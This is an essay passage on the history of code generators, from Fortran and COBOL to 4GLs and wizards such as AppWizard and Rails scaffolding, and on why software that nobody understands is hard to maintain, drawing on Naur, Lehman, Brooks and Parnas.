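# Code generators, visual programming and AI: what happens to software whose makers do not understand its code

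## What does it take to change a program after it is written?

A computer program starts as source code, text that people write and read in an artificial language such as COBOL or C. One line might multiply a price by a quantity and store the answer under the name "total". The computer's processor cannot run that line directly. It runs machine code, long strings of numbers that encode very small steps, such as fetching a value, multiplying two values or storing the result. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine code, and almost nobody reads its output.

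A code generator also turns one description of a program into another, but its output is source code, and its input may be a filled-in form, a diagram or a few sentences of English. Since the 1950s, companies and researchers have offered many tools that they said would let people make software without knowing how to program, or without reading the code. Many of these tools do produce programs that work at first. Any problems tend to appear later, when the business needs the program to do something else and somebody has to find out how it works. How serious they are depends on what changing a program involves, and programmers had learned a good deal about that from code they wrote by hand.

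### Maintenance

Programmers use the word maintenance for every change to a program after its first release, though it is a poor word, since software does not wear out. Schneidewind (1987), in *The State of Software Maintenance*, defined it as modification after delivery to correct faults, to improve the product or to adapt it to a changed environment. Those purposes match the usual three kinds of maintenance. In a program that prints invoices, fixing a tax rounding error is corrective maintenance, adjusting the program to a change in the tax or to new printers is adaptive, and adding a monthly summary for the sales staff is perfective. The US National Bureau of Standards' *Guidance on Software Maintenance* (1983) counted additions like the summary as maintenance, though some people would call them new development, because they extend a system already in operation and usually fall to the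 same staff.

The best-known figures on maintenance come from Benet Lientz and Burton Swanson of the University of California at Los Angeles. *Characteristics of application software maintenance* reports their first survey, a questionnaire sent to 120 organisations, of which 69 replied. From late 1977 they surveyed 487 data-processing departments, the offices that wrote and ran a company's business software. These departments spent about half of their staff time on maintenance. According to Schneidewind's summary, the average application had some 55 programs and 23,000 statements and was growing by more than 10 per cent a year.

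Later writers have misreported the split between kinds of maintenance, often by mixing figures from the pilot and the main survey. DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance* gives the 1980 book's figures as 51.3 per cent perfective, 23.6 per cent adaptive, 21.7 per cent corrective and 3.4 per cent other. Enhancements for users alone took 41.8 per cent of the total. If these numbers are right, a tool that wrote faultless code would have saved the departments about a fifth of their maintenance work, or a tenth of their staff time.

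The pilot's percentages may be wrong. Schach, Jin and colleagues (2003) pointed out in *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories* that the managers had estimated them without measuring anything, and that only half of the managers even claimed to have reasonably accurate data. Schach and colleagues instead classified the changes made to the code of a commercial real-time product, the Linux kernel and GCC, a widely used set of compilers. Corrections made up 53 or 57 per cent of all changes, depending on the unit of counting, against 17.4 per cent in the pilot. These figures are not directly comparable, because the managers had estimated hours rather than counted changes. Converting to hours would probably widen the gap, since other researchers had found that a correction takes more effort than an enhancement of similar size. A more serious difficulty is that users of an operating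 system ask for different things than users of payroll software. The pilot's low share of corrections is best taken as a rough guess about business software of the 1970s. Even in the three measured products, more than 40 per cent of the changes were not corrections.

The other headline figure, half of staff time, is easy to misread. *Easing the Software Maintenance Burden* (1981), a report on the survey in the trade newsletter EDP Analyzer, put it at 45 per cent and noted that it had hardly changed since 1972, although programming methods had improved. Lientz and Swanson's explanation was that programs which are easier to change attract more requests for change. One company told the newsletter that its new data-management software had made enhancements much easier and that its backlog of requests had grown. A constant maintenance budget therefore does not prove that a tool failed. The cost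 of a given change is a better measure, but few studies report it.

### Why programs change, and why changing them gets harder

Meir Lehman, who had studied IBM's programming process in the late 1960s, thought "maintenance" was the wrong word and preferred "program evolution". His observations grew into eight "laws". Under the law of continuing change, as stated in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* (Lehman, 1996), a program in use must be continually adapted or it will satisfy its users less and less. He meant this only for E-type programs, those that do a job in the real world. A routine that sorts a list of numbers has a fixed specification and is finished once it is correct, but an invoicing program is never finished, partly because installing it changes how the office works. Staff who no longer type invoices notice the next thing they still have to type, and whatever the first version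 left out for lack of time or money starts to irritate them.

Under Lehman's law of increasing complexity, repeated changes to a program multiply the connections between its parts, and its structure deteriorates unless somebody works to prevent it. That work takes effort away from new features, so in Lehman's view a program's growth slows with age whether or not the team does it.

*The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviewed four decades of research and listed nine main investigations of open-source software. All nine confirmed Lehman's law of continuing change, but eight went against his law of increasing complexity. Most of the tests of increasing complexity were indirect. Researchers plotted the size of a program over time and reasoned that the curve should flatten if complexity were slowing the work, but many large projects grew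 faster and faster. One study measured the complexity of Linux directly, and its results also went against the law. However, the law says that complexity increases "unless work is done" to contain it, and a project with many able contributors may simply be doing that work. It seems that a team can hold off decay if it puts in enough effort.

Programmers now call the cost of putting that work off technical debt. Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, compared shipping "first time code" to borrowing money. It speeds up development as long as the team soon repays the debt with a rewrite, and until then every minute spent on code that is not quite right counts as interest. *Reframing Technical Debt* (Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that specialists agreed on in 2016, under which technical debt consists of design or coding choices that are expedient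 in the short term but make future changes more costly or impossible. The principal is what it would cost now to build the better solution, and the interest is the extra cost in the meantime from slower work and additional defects. Suppose that a programmer in a hurry types the tax rate into forty places in an invoicing program instead of one. The principal is the cost of replacing the forty entries with one, and the interest is the cost of finding all forty whenever the rate changes, plus the errors caused by any that are missed.

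Under this definition, even ugly code accrues no interest if no one ever edits it again, which will matter for generated code.

Cunningham later complained that people had taken the debt metaphor as a licence to write bad code. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham explained that the debt was the gap between the program and the team's present understanding of its subject. On this view, a well-kept program contains some understanding, but a team that adds features for years and never reorganises the program ends up with one that "simply does not contain any understanding".

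### Naur's theory of a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the knowledge in programmers' heads. He considered the program text and its documents by-products that could not contain the essential part of that knowledge. He began with two cases that he knew at first hand or from people who did.

In one case, group A had written a good compiler for a programming language, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the full annotated program text, extensive written design discussion, and the right to ask group A for advice. It sent its plans to group A for review. In several major cases, group B had overlooked facilities built into the compiler's structure, although the documents discussed them at length, and had proposed patches that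 would have wrecked the design. Group A saw this at once and could offer simple solutions within the existing structure. Later, other programmers took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

The other case was a system of some 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production, which its producer adapted to each customer's plant. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time for years, since it was being designed. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated program text, and could not think of any other document that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they regularly ran into difficulties that the fault-finders easily cleared up.

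Naur called the insiders' knowledge a theory, a word he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone with a theory in Ryle's sense can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer with a theory of a program can explain how each part of it corresponds to something in the world, and which parts of the world it leaves out. The programmer can also say why each part is as it is, and can respond constructively to a request for change by seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does.

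Naur rested most of his argument on the last ability. He held that people cannot reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than they can write down rules for recognising a face, and that documents therefore cannot convey them. There are usually many ways to make a given change that all give the program the correct behaviour. Some extend its design naturally and others are patches stuck on the side, and only a person with the theory can tell which are which. If this is right, people should not expect modifications to be cheap in general, because editing the text is not the main expense.

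Naur therefore considered a program alive as long as a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and dead once that team breaks up. A dead program may still run and produce useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can answer intelligently. To revive it, a new team has to rebuild the theory. Naur thought this "strictly impossible" from documents alone, though he allowed that a new team will hardly ever lack all contact with the old one. Even then he expected revival to be costly and to leave the programmers with a theory that did not quite fit the text. He preferred to discard the text and let the new team solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more and possibly less.

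He gave no figures for that. The GAO, the American government's audit office, had also observed that understanding an old program may be more trouble than building a new one, but it blamed poor documentation, which a team can improve. Naur also did not consider one argument against discarding old code. Schneidewind reports the view of Laszlo Belady, who had worked with Lehman, that even inelegant software embodies a wealth of experience and deserves study. A team that starts again will have to rediscover every odd exception the old program handled.

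### Can documents, tests and code carry the theory?

Most working programmers would object that Naur places too much of a program's theory in its programmers' heads. *Holding A Theory*, by the blogger codepoetics, argues that the theory is spread across people, organisations, documents and source files, and that the program itself passes on part of it. On this reading, Group B had all the information it needed but did not know which of it mattered. If a compiler offers simple ways to add features, its makers ought to be able to document them where a newcomer will find them.

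Naur's compiler case only partly supports this. The documents discussed the crucial facts at length, which goes against the idea that nobody could express them. But group B, which was motivated and competent, had those documents and still went wrong. A better guide to them might have helped, or the group might have overlooked that too. Nobody tried one, so the case doesn't show which. Automated tests, which run a program and check its results, would not have helped much. They catch changes that break something, and group B's patches would presumably have worked and passed.

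The monitoring system is weaker evidence for Naur's argument than it looks. Naur stressed that the fault-finders could not imagine a useful additional document, but they had known the system for years. He should have asked the customers' programmers, who did need something better. The fault-finders also relied on the annotated program text, so a reader with enough background could learn a good deal from it.

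Two anecdotes cannot support the words "strictly impossible", but a more modest claim is enough for now. A program's text, documents and tests preserve what it does and some of the reasons for it. A newcomer must still work out which of those reasons matter for a particular change, and the quickest way to learn that is from someone who already knows.

### Why nobody reads what a compiler writes

This makes the compiler a puzzle. No person wrote the machine code in a running program, and nobody can say why each instruction is as it is. By Naur's definitions the code was never alive, but this does not harm its owners.

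Programmers do not suffer from not understanding machine code because they never change it. When the tax law changes, a programmer edits the source code and runs the compiler again, and new machine code replaces the old. The National Bureau of Standards noted that when the operating system underneath an application changes, recompiling the source is sometimes the only maintenance needed. The team needs a theory of the source code, and tangled machine code does not make the program harder to change.

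Three conditions make this possible, and they apply to any generator whose output people hope to ignore:

1. People edit only the generator's input. If someone alters the output by hand, the next run of the generator wipes out the alteration. The usual remedy is to stop running the generator, and then the output has become the maintained source, the text that people edit when the program has to change.
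2. The translation is dependable. The same input must produce the same behaviour every time, according to rules that the programmer can learn, so that reading the input is enough to know what the program will do. Perfection is not necessary. Compilers have faults too, and over a third of the changes that Schach and colleagues counted in GCC were corrections. But those faults are rare enough in daily use that a programmer with a wrong result looks first, and nearly always rightly, in the source code.
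3. Errors come back in terms of the input. A compiler's complaint points to a line of source code, and with the usual tools a programmer can follow a running program line by line in the source. If the only clue to a failure lay in the machine code, somebody would have to learn to read machine code.

These conditions are an inference from the compiler's case, not an established standard. For each of the tools that follow, they will be used to test only whether people can safely leave the generated code unread. A tool that passes may still leave its users with plenty of maintenance, because they need a theory of the input as well. Lehman estimated that high-level languages, which need compilers, make writing code three to five times faster, but that this makes little difference to a whole project because writing code is a small part of the work.

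Two companies in EDP Analyzer's report show how the conditions apply in practice, though both accounts come from satisfied customers early on. The chemicals firm Monsanto used an IBM tool called ADF for a database of its materials. Each time the program ran, ADF combined ready-made modules according to parameters that programmers had set, so there was no generated code to edit. ADF could handle 34 of the 47 types of transaction, and programmers coded the other 13 by hand. In the first year no programming error stopped the system, and adding features was far easier than in COBOL.

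Western Carriers Underwriters, a small Californian insurer, used a generator that wrote COBOL. In a year and a half, two programmers built over 200 programs with it, totalling some 500,000 lines, and found no coding errors in the generated part. When they had to enhance a program, however, they generally edited the COBOL directly instead of using the generator, so they had to read the generated code even though it was reliable. They managed because the generator gave every program the same layout. When the firm split its policy numbers into three separate fields in January 1981, they had to change only one subroutine in each program that used them. They had also generated the programs themselves, whereas a newcomer would have had half a million lines to learn, with the standard layout as a guide.

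## Why has software without programmers been promised so often?

Programmers operated the tools at Monsanto and Western Carriers Underwriters, and both firms valued the tools for getting more work out of the same staff. Since the 1950s, many vendors have gone further and promised tools that would let scientists, accountants or managers write their own software. Fortran, one of the first, came closer to this than most of its successors.

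### Automatic programming and Fortran

Before 1954 almost every programmer wrote either machine code or assembly language, which replaces the numbers of machine code with short names but still spells out each small step. John Backus (1976), in *Programming in America*, recalled that programming had hardly any general principles and that a program's success depended mainly on the programmer's private techniques. Others thought much of the work was drudgery. *Digital Computers Advanced Coding Techniques* (1954) divides the preparation of a program into eight steps, from analysing the problem to analysing the results. It classes three of them (coding, typing and debugging, which means finding and removing errors) as essentially routine work that a computer could in principle take over. People called handing such work to a computer "automatic coding" or "automatic programming".

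IBM (1954) put figures on the promise when it published its plans for Fortran, a language of near-mathematical formulas for its new 704 computer. It estimated that, of every dollar a customer spent on solving an average problem, less than 25 cents went on analysing the problem and planning the program, about 25 cents on running the finished program, and the rest on coding and debugging. Since Fortran "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging", customers could expect to solve problems for less than half the cost. Many more people would be able to use the 704 without expensive training, because much of what a Fortran programmer had to know was mathematics they already knew. IBM also expected each of its future computers to have a translator for a very similar language, which would save customers the expense of rewriting their programs when they replaced the machine.

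Backus, who led the project, later admitted how much of this was hope. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), he called his team "hopelessly optimistic" about debugging, since the 1954 plans contained nothing to help users find errors in formulas. The team told customers that the translator would be ready in about six months, and kept saying so until they finished it more than two years later, in April 1957. Most customers had not believed them, because earlier automatic programming systems had slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten, and the more visionary promoters had claimed that these systems had almost human powers of understanding what a user wanted.

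The finished Fortran system was good. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program of 47 Fortran statements in four hours. The translator turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong, but the programmer traced the fault to one of the Fortran statements, rewrote it and got the right answer without looking at the machine code. Coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging. The team warned that one example chosen by a system's own developers seldom proves much. The speed of adoption is better evidence. By the autumn of 1958, according to Backus, Fortran was producing more than half of the machine instructions for some sixty 704 installations, whose staff had been sceptical three years earlier.

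One of the team's goals was for engineers and scientists to write their own programs, and many did. Unlike many buyers of later tools, they already used a precise notation for their problems, which Fortran imitated, and they understood the calculation better than any programmer they could have hired. They still had to learn to program, though it was much less work than before.

### English for accountants and managers

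Business users had no such notation, and Grace Hopper, who led the work on automatic programming at the computer maker Remington Rand, was sure that they would not learn one. *Grace Hopper Writes "Flow-Matic" for the UNIVAC II*, from the website History of Information, quotes her as saying that anyone who wanted business people to use mathematical symbols should first try teaching the symbols to vice-presidents, a colonel or an admiral, as she had. In late 1953 she proposed a language of English keywords instead. Her managers thought the idea infeasible, but her team built a prototype, and the language went on general release in 1958 as FLOW-MATIC.

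In the preface to its *UNIVAC FLOW-MATIC Programming System* (1958), Sperry Rand told customers that accountants and operating managers could use the language with little training, as long as they knew what system they wanted and could describe it. But according to the introduction, a user had to design the data system, define each run completely and draw three successive charts before writing any FLOW-MATIC code, and had to know how the computer read data, performed operations and delivered results. Every installation would still need "experienced, career programmers" to find and correct flaws and to solve the difficult problems. One chapter teaches machine coding for the jobs that FLOW-MATIC could not express.

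COBOL adopted FLOW-MATIC's English style. A committee of computer manufacturers and government users designed the language after a meeting at the Pentagon in May 1959, where those present agreed unanimously that more people should be able to program. According to committee member Jean Sammet's later history of the language, excerpted in XPUB's *Materials*, the designers expected novices to write COBOL and managers to read it. They concentrated on making it easy to read and gave little thought to making it easy to learn, but they never set a test of whether managers could read it.

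Ben Shneiderman, in *The Relationship Between COBOL and Computer Science*, explained that English words were not enough because the meaning of a program is at least as hard as its grammar. Any manager can read a line of COBOL that says to multiply the price by the quantity. But to judge whether it is right, the manager must know whether the price includes tax at that point, which other lines have altered the quantity, and what happens to a returned item. Shneiderman also objected to a textbook that called payroll a "relatively simple" problem, since nobody who had written a serious payroll program would agree.

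COBOL did let firms move their programs, and programmers their skills, from one make of computer to another, as the Department of Defense had wanted. Shneiderman credited the language with enormously expanding business computing and creating a large community of programmers. The blogger Vivek Haldar cites a retrospective according to which companies could train ordinary people to write useful COBOL in a few months. The promise of wider access therefore came true in part, because accountants could become programmers more quickly than before, but few managers wrote programs while remaining managers.

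### Application development without programmers

James Martin, a British consultant who had worked at IBM, made the promise in the title of his 1982 book, *Application Development Without Programmers*. He told managers that the number of computers was growing faster than anyone could train programmers, and that the queue of requests at a typical data-processing department was so long that users had stopped asking for much of what they needed. His remedy was to let users build systems themselves with query languages, report generators and application generators, which vendors sold as fourth-generation languages. One of his main examples was the Santa Fe railway, where operations staff had built a large freight-handling system with a Sperry Univac tool called MAPPER.

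Despite the title, Martin expected some programmers to remain. He wanted professionals to run the databases and build the most demanding systems, with analysts helping users to do the rest. Users took up the simpler tools for queries and reports, but the larger claims for fourth-generation languages had a mixed record. Martin later had a financial interest in automating programming, with significant stakes in at least four companies that sold tools for generating software from designs.

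In 1981 the small British company D.J. "AI" Systems released The Last One, which made a similar offer to microcomputer owners. Its name implied that nobody would need to write or buy another program. The user picked operations from menus and answered questions about files, screens and calculations, and The Last One wrote a program in BASIC, the usual language for small computers at the time. This could work for keeping a list of customers or printing a simple report. The user still had to decide what the files should contain and in what order the program should do things, and a job that did not fit the menus required someone who could edit BASIC. The microcomputer industry sold far more programs after 1981 than before, and programmers wrote nearly all of them.

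### Parnas and Brooks

In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas drew a general conclusion from this history. He had resigned that June from a panel advising the American government on computing for missile defence, and he explained why in a series of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He recalled that the oldest paper he knew on automatic programming, from the 1940s, concerned a system in which the programmer typed a short code such as CLA and the computer punched the right holes in a paper tape. Later the term meant Fortran. He concluded that "automatic programming" had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available".

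Parnas supported this by considering two kinds of description a user could write. If the description sets out the steps of a solution, writing it is already programming. If it states only the result wanted, a computer may be able to find the steps, but the program it produces will usually be "woefully inefficient". He added that people make mistakes in the second kind of description too. The first half of this argument has held up better than the second, because computers have become far faster since 1985 and databases now answer queries that state only the result wanted, often very efficiently. But a database query is a limited kind of request, and its author must still know exactly what to ask for.

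Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, went further in the essay *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He divided the difficulties of software into two kinds. Essential difficulties come from the software itself, with its interlocking concepts of data, rules and operations. Accidental difficulties come from the means of building it, such as awkward machine instructions, scarce memory or long waits for results. An invoicing program must handle returned goods and a mid-year change in tax rules whatever language the programmer uses, but the language determines whether the programmer must also keep track of where the computer stores the tax rate.

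Brooks found four essential difficulties: software is complex, it must conform to institutions and systems that other people designed, it is invisible, and its users constantly want it changed. He predicted that no single development would, within a decade, bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity. If accidental work takes up a fraction *a* of the total, removing it makes a project 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. The gain is twofold when *a* is a half, and a tenfold gain requires *a* to be nine tenths. Brooks believed that high-level languages and other advances had already removed most of the accidental work, so it made up less than nine tenths of what remained.

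Brooks agreed with Parnas about automatic programming but allowed that program generators worked well for some jobs, such as sorting data or solving differential equations. These problems can be described by a few parameters, and they have many known methods of solution and explicit rules for choosing among them. He thought it very unlikely that ordinary software would ever meet these conditions. Monsanto's experience with ADF, which handled most kinds of transaction but not all, roughly fits his account.

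Brooks was even harder on graphical programming. He thought flowcharts were a poor picture of a program's structure, and the screens of his day were too small to show a detailed diagram with enough of its surroundings. His main objection was that software has no natural shape in space. A diagram of a computer chip can follow the chip's layout, but a program has a flow of control, a flow of data, patterns of dependency and an order in time, and a drawing of one leaves out the others. Bigger screens have dealt only with the objection about screen size. Researchers can test whether people nevertheless understand diagrams more easily than text, but Brooks offered no such test.

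A good reply to Brooks is that removing accidental work can bring large gains. He himself credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. IBM estimated in 1954 that coding and debugging took more than three quarters of the time between posing a problem and having the answer, so removing them would have made the work over four times as fast. That is worth having even if the essential difficulty remains. Brooks's prediction also depends on how much accidental work was left in 1986, and he gave no measurement of it. Another benefit, besides speed, is that a scientist who can write a small program in an afternoon may get one that no programmer would ever have had time to write.

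Brooks's pessimism is more justified, however, for programs that people have to keep changing. Lehman observed that installing a program changes what its users want. This is an essential difficulty in Brooks's sense, and a tool that makes the first version quickly does not stop the requests for changes. It may make each request less work to meet, which is a reason to buy the tool but not to expect that nobody will have to understand the program.

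### Why the promise returns

The plainest reason is the cost of programmers. Backus proposed Fortran largely because the programmers at a computer centre cost at least as much as the computer, and because this would get worse as computers became cheaper. Press reports in *Developing COBOL* that, according to a 1959 survey, the average data-processing installation spent $800,000 on programming. Every later fall in hardware prices has made salaries a larger share of the total cost, so each generation of managers has faced a worse version of the problem.

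The shortage is partly a result of the tools' success. One company told EDP Analyzer that easier changes bring more requests. Cheaper programming also makes it worthwhile to computerise jobs that nobody would have considered before. A tool can therefore do everything reasonable that its vendor claimed and still leave the data-processing department as far behind as ever, which makes the department willing to listen to the next vendor.

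Vendors gain from overstatement, too. IBM and Sperry Rand sold computers, and customers who could not get programs written had little reason to buy more machines. The Computer History Museum's *Introducing a New Language for Automatic Programming Univac Flow-Matic* describes a sales brochure with seven numbered boxes, each promising a saving, and praise from an unnamed "Typical FLOW-MATIC User". But Backus and his colleagues plainly believed what they told their customers, so salesmanship was not the only reason for such promises.

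The promise is also easy to believe, because most people can say in a sentence what they want a program to do. Stephan Schwab (2025), in *Why We've Tried to Replace Developers Every Decade Since 1969*, gives the example of a shop that wants to check its stock, take a payment and send a confirmation when a customer places an order. But another order may have reserved the last item, the customer may pay only part of the price, or the email service may be down, and somebody has to decide what happens in each case. Schwab is a consultant who sells advice on software projects, and his history is loose in places, but he is right about this for every tool up to about 2020. He extends the point to AI, where it needs separate evidence, because the systems behind vibe coding, in which people build software by prompting an AI without looking at the code, can often suggest what to do about a partly paid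 order, which The Last One could not.

Finally, people stop counting a tool as automatic programming once they are used to it, as Parnas's history of the phrase implies. Fortran automated most of what "coding" meant in 1954, but by 1960 writing Fortran was itself called coding, so the next vendor could promise to eliminate coding.

### Did managers want to be rid of programmers?

Some scholars have looked for the cause in the relations between managers and their staff. In *Programmers and Managers* (1977), the American sociologist Philip Kraft argued that employers were deskilling programming, breaking the craft into simple tasks that cheaper and more replaceable people could do. He drew on Harry Braverman's study of how managers had taken control of factory and office work by separating planning from execution. In Kraft's account, a few analysts designed the systems while many coders filled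 in the details. He saw structured programming, the practice of building every program from a small set of standard patterns, as the managers' substitute for machines that could write programs, because it made programmers' work uniform and easier to supervise.

Some of the vendors' own documents support Kraft. Sperry Rand suggested that an expert programmer could concentrate on defining and analysing a problem and leave less experienced people as many of the later steps as they could handle. In a 1965 briefing for managers, cited by Haldar, Honeywell conceded that a highly skilled assembly programmer could write more efficient programs than a COBOL compiler, but asked how many such people an average installation could find or even needed.

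Yet the early tools did not come from managers who wanted control. Hopper's managers rejected her idea at first, and Backus, a programmer, proposed Fortran to his boss. On structured programming, Parnas reported eight years after Kraft's book that academics' proposals had hardly changed how people wrote real programs, especially for the military, and that programming was still "a trial and error craft". If managers had been trying to turn it into an assembly line, they had made little progress.

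In *The Computer Boys Take Over* (2010), the historian Nathan Ensmenger describes how employers complained of a shortage of programmers from the 1950s onwards. For a long time they had no agreed idea of what made a good programmer, so they hired people based on aptitude tests and puzzles. These programmers gained influence over how companies worked, which established managers resented. Ensmenger interprets the recurring talk of a "software crisis" partly as a dispute over who should control the computer, and the enthusiasm for languages like COBOL partly as a hope of depending less on specialists. This explains why the promise of software without programmers attracted managers. It is a weaker explanation for the spread of Fortran, whose first customers were scientific and engineering installations that could count the hours it saved.

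If the tools were meant to reduce the number of programmers, they failed. The US Census Bureau counted about 450,000 people in information technology occupations in 1970 and 4.6 million in 2014. That category is wider than programming, and its growth does not refute Kraft, because the number of Braverman's clerks also grew while their work became more routine. Pay is a better test. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median wage of software developers in 2023 at about $132,000, compared with about $48,000 for all occupations, which would be surprising after half a century of successful deskilling. Some tasks did lose their value, and hardly anyone now makes a living converting other people's designs into assembly language. But most of the people who would have done that work in 1955 were succeeded by people who wrote and maintained larger programs in COBOL or Fortran.

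## Why is wizard-generated code hard to change?

The Last One built a BASIC program from its user's answers to a series of questions. In the 1990s Microsoft offered professional programmers a similar tool, AppWizard, as part of Visual C++, its system for writing Windows programs in C++. Programmers call such a tool a wizard. It asks questions in a series of dialogue boxes and then writes starter code once. Microsoft promised less than the makers of The Last One had, and AppWizard did what Microsoft promised. It gave programmers a working skeleton in a few minutes, and they expected to write the rest themselves. They ran into difficulty when they wanted to change one of their answers.

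### What a wizard writes

Windows programs of the time needed a lot of code for resizing windows, drawing toolbars and running menus, and most of it was nearly the same in every program. According to Marshall Brain's tutorial *Understanding the AppWizard and ClassWizard in Visual C++ Version 6.x*, programmers typically started from an old program that worked and removed what the new one did not need. AppWizard instead gave them a clean copy of the common code to start from.

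Microsoft's *The MFC AppWizard (EXE version)* lists the questions, which filled up to six screens. The programmer chose, for example, whether the program would show one document at a time, several, or only a dialogue box, whether it would use a database, and what its toolbars would look like. Kate Gregory's textbook *Special Edition Using Visual C++ 6* (1998) describes the result as hundreds of lines of code, plus menus, help text and pictures, in as many as 20 files. The new program ran at once. Its File menu opened the usual box for choosing a file, but choosing one did nothing.

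Walter Oney's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain!* (1997) explains how AppWizard generated code. AppWizard stored the programmer's answers as a list of names and values, then used them to fill in code templates. It replaced placeholders with values such as the project's name, and kept or dropped blocks of code depending on answers such as whether the program should have a help system.

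Ruby on Rails, which the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson released in 2004, is a framework for building websites, meaning ready-made code to which programmers add their own. Its scaffolding command does a wizard's job without the dialogue boxes. A programmer types one line that names a kind of record and its fields, such as a member with a name and an email address. Rails then writes a dozen or so files: instructions for creating the database table, web pages for listing, showing, adding and editing members, the code that connects the pages to the table, and some tests. As the name "scaffolding" suggests, programmers are supposed to replace most of the pages as they build the real site.

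Rails leaves more of the work to the framework than AppWizard did. The file that represents a member starts out almost empty because Rails looks up the table's columns while the site is running. When the table gains a column, that file needs no edit, but the web pages are ordinary text, and somebody has to add a box for it to the form.

### Running a generator once or at every change

Brain told readers that they would use AppWizard exactly once for each application. After that, they maintained the application by editing the generated code. With other generators, programmers maintain the input instead and run the generator again at every change.

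The journalist and programmer Bill Venners described a generator of the repeated kind in *Orthogonality and the DRY Principle* (2003), his interview with the programming writers Andrew Hunt and David Thomas. His team's database schema, the written description of its tables, changed with every release. He wrote a generator that read the schema and produced the C code connecting the database to the rest of the program, and the team ran it again after each change. Venners said that once he had fixed the bugs in the generator, the C code never had any.

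A Microsoft developer had a much worse time with a generator for nearly the same job. In Microsoft's *Code Generators*, the developer called the generated code generally very good. But the generator wrote a full set of operations to create, read, update and delete records for every table, and the developer refused to keep code that nobody had asked for or tested. The team also had to adjust some of the remaining code. It had to repeat the deletions and adjustments every time it changed its schema, which was often, and the process was "fast becoming more trouble than it's worth".

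The two generators may have been equally good. Venners's team edited only the schema, which it had to write anyway, while the Microsoft team edited the output. Some of those edits were optional, since unused code does little harm in a file that nobody reads, but the team made the others because the code did not meet its requirements. Generated code seems to have often needed such edits. In *Re: Code Generators*, a 1998 exchange on a discussion list about compilers, a programmer who had written such tools for 15 years reported that their output could go to customers unedited about 80 per cent of the time. The rest needed hand edits, which the programmer had to redo after every fix or improvement to the generator.

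A generator is also one more program to maintain. Venners's manager once argued against building one for this reason, and Venners later decided that the manager was right in that case.

### An invented example: a sports club adds a field

Suppose a sports club uses a wizard to make a membership program. The wizard asks which fields the club wants and writes 900 lines of code in nine files. The figures in this example are invented, but the files are typical. Over the next year Ruth, a volunteer who can program a little, changes 40 of those lines. She makes the program require a parent's name for members under 18, highlight people who have not paid, and work out each member's age. She also rewords some labels and puts the exported columns in the order that the sport's national federation wants.

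Then the club decides to record an emergency phone number for every member. The number must appear wherever the program stores, shows, checks or exports a member's details, which comes to 12 lines in seven files.

| File | Lines the wizard wrote | Lines Ruth changed | Lines the new field needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the database table | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Member record | 90 | 4 | 2 |
| Reading and writing the database | 210 | 0 | 4 |
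| Entry form | 160 | 6 | 2 |
| Checks before saving | 110 | 18 | 1 |
| List of members | 120 | 8 | 1 |
| Export to a spreadsheet | 60 | 4 | 1 |
| Menus and start-up (two files) | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 900 | 40 | 12 |

If Ruth runs the wizard again and adds the phone number to its list of fields, she gets all 12 lines in the right places within five minutes but loses her own 40 lines. If she kept a copy of the old files, she can put her lines back, but she has to work out what each was for. She will have to do this again for the next new field, when she may have 60 lines to restore.

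If she edits by hand instead, her own changes are safe, but she has to find 12 places among 900 lines. Searching for an existing field such as the email address will turn up most of them, but she may miss others without noticing. For example, the file that reads and writes the database has separate instructions for adding a new member and for updating an existing one. If she forgets the second, the form will accept an emergency number for any existing member, which on the day of the change means all 400, but never store it.

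Ruth can also combine the two by regenerating the two affected files that she never touched, which supplies five of the 12 lines, and typing in the other seven. *Special Edition Using Visual C++ 6* describes a better method for programmers who regretted one of their AppWizard answers. They ran AppWizard twice in empty folders, once with their original answers and once with that answer changed, then used a file-comparison program to list the differences and copied those into the real project. For Ruth, the comparison would show exactly the 12 lines.

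This removes most of the searching, as long as she remembers her old answers and still has the same version of the wizard. But the club also wants the number to be compulsory for members under 18. That change belongs in Ruth's rule about parents, which the wizard did not write, so comparing the wizard's files cannot reveal it. The programmer Ayende makes a similar point in *Are Designers, Wizards, etc. inherently Bad?* Once clients have the generated form, they ask for yellow rows for debts, red ones for big debts and an icon for late returns. Every such request adds code that the wizard cannot reproduce.

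### "Evil Wizards"

In the "Evil Wizards" section of *The Pragmatic Programmer* (1999), Hunt and Thomas advise programmers to understand all of a wizard's code before putting it in their programs. Code Craftsmanship Saturdays' *Pragmatic Programmer Tips* reprints their tip, "Don't Use Wizard Code You Don't Understand". In the interview with Venners, Thomas said that an AppWizard skeleton was 2,000 lines long and that most people who used it, "to their shame", did not understand those lines.

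One objection is that professionals constantly depend on code they have never read, including compilers, operating systems and the libraries of ready-made routines that come with a language. Hunt and Thomas anticipated this. *Wizards Are Dangerous*, a page on C2 Wiki, a site where programmers argued about their craft, reports their book's answer that library code stays separate, whereas wizard code becomes an integral part of the programmer's own application. One contributor was unconvinced, arguing that programmers always have the wizard's source code and can study it when they need to. The contributor added that a newcomer to a system who insists on understanding everything first will produce nothing for two weeks, and that working code is one of the best ways to learn.

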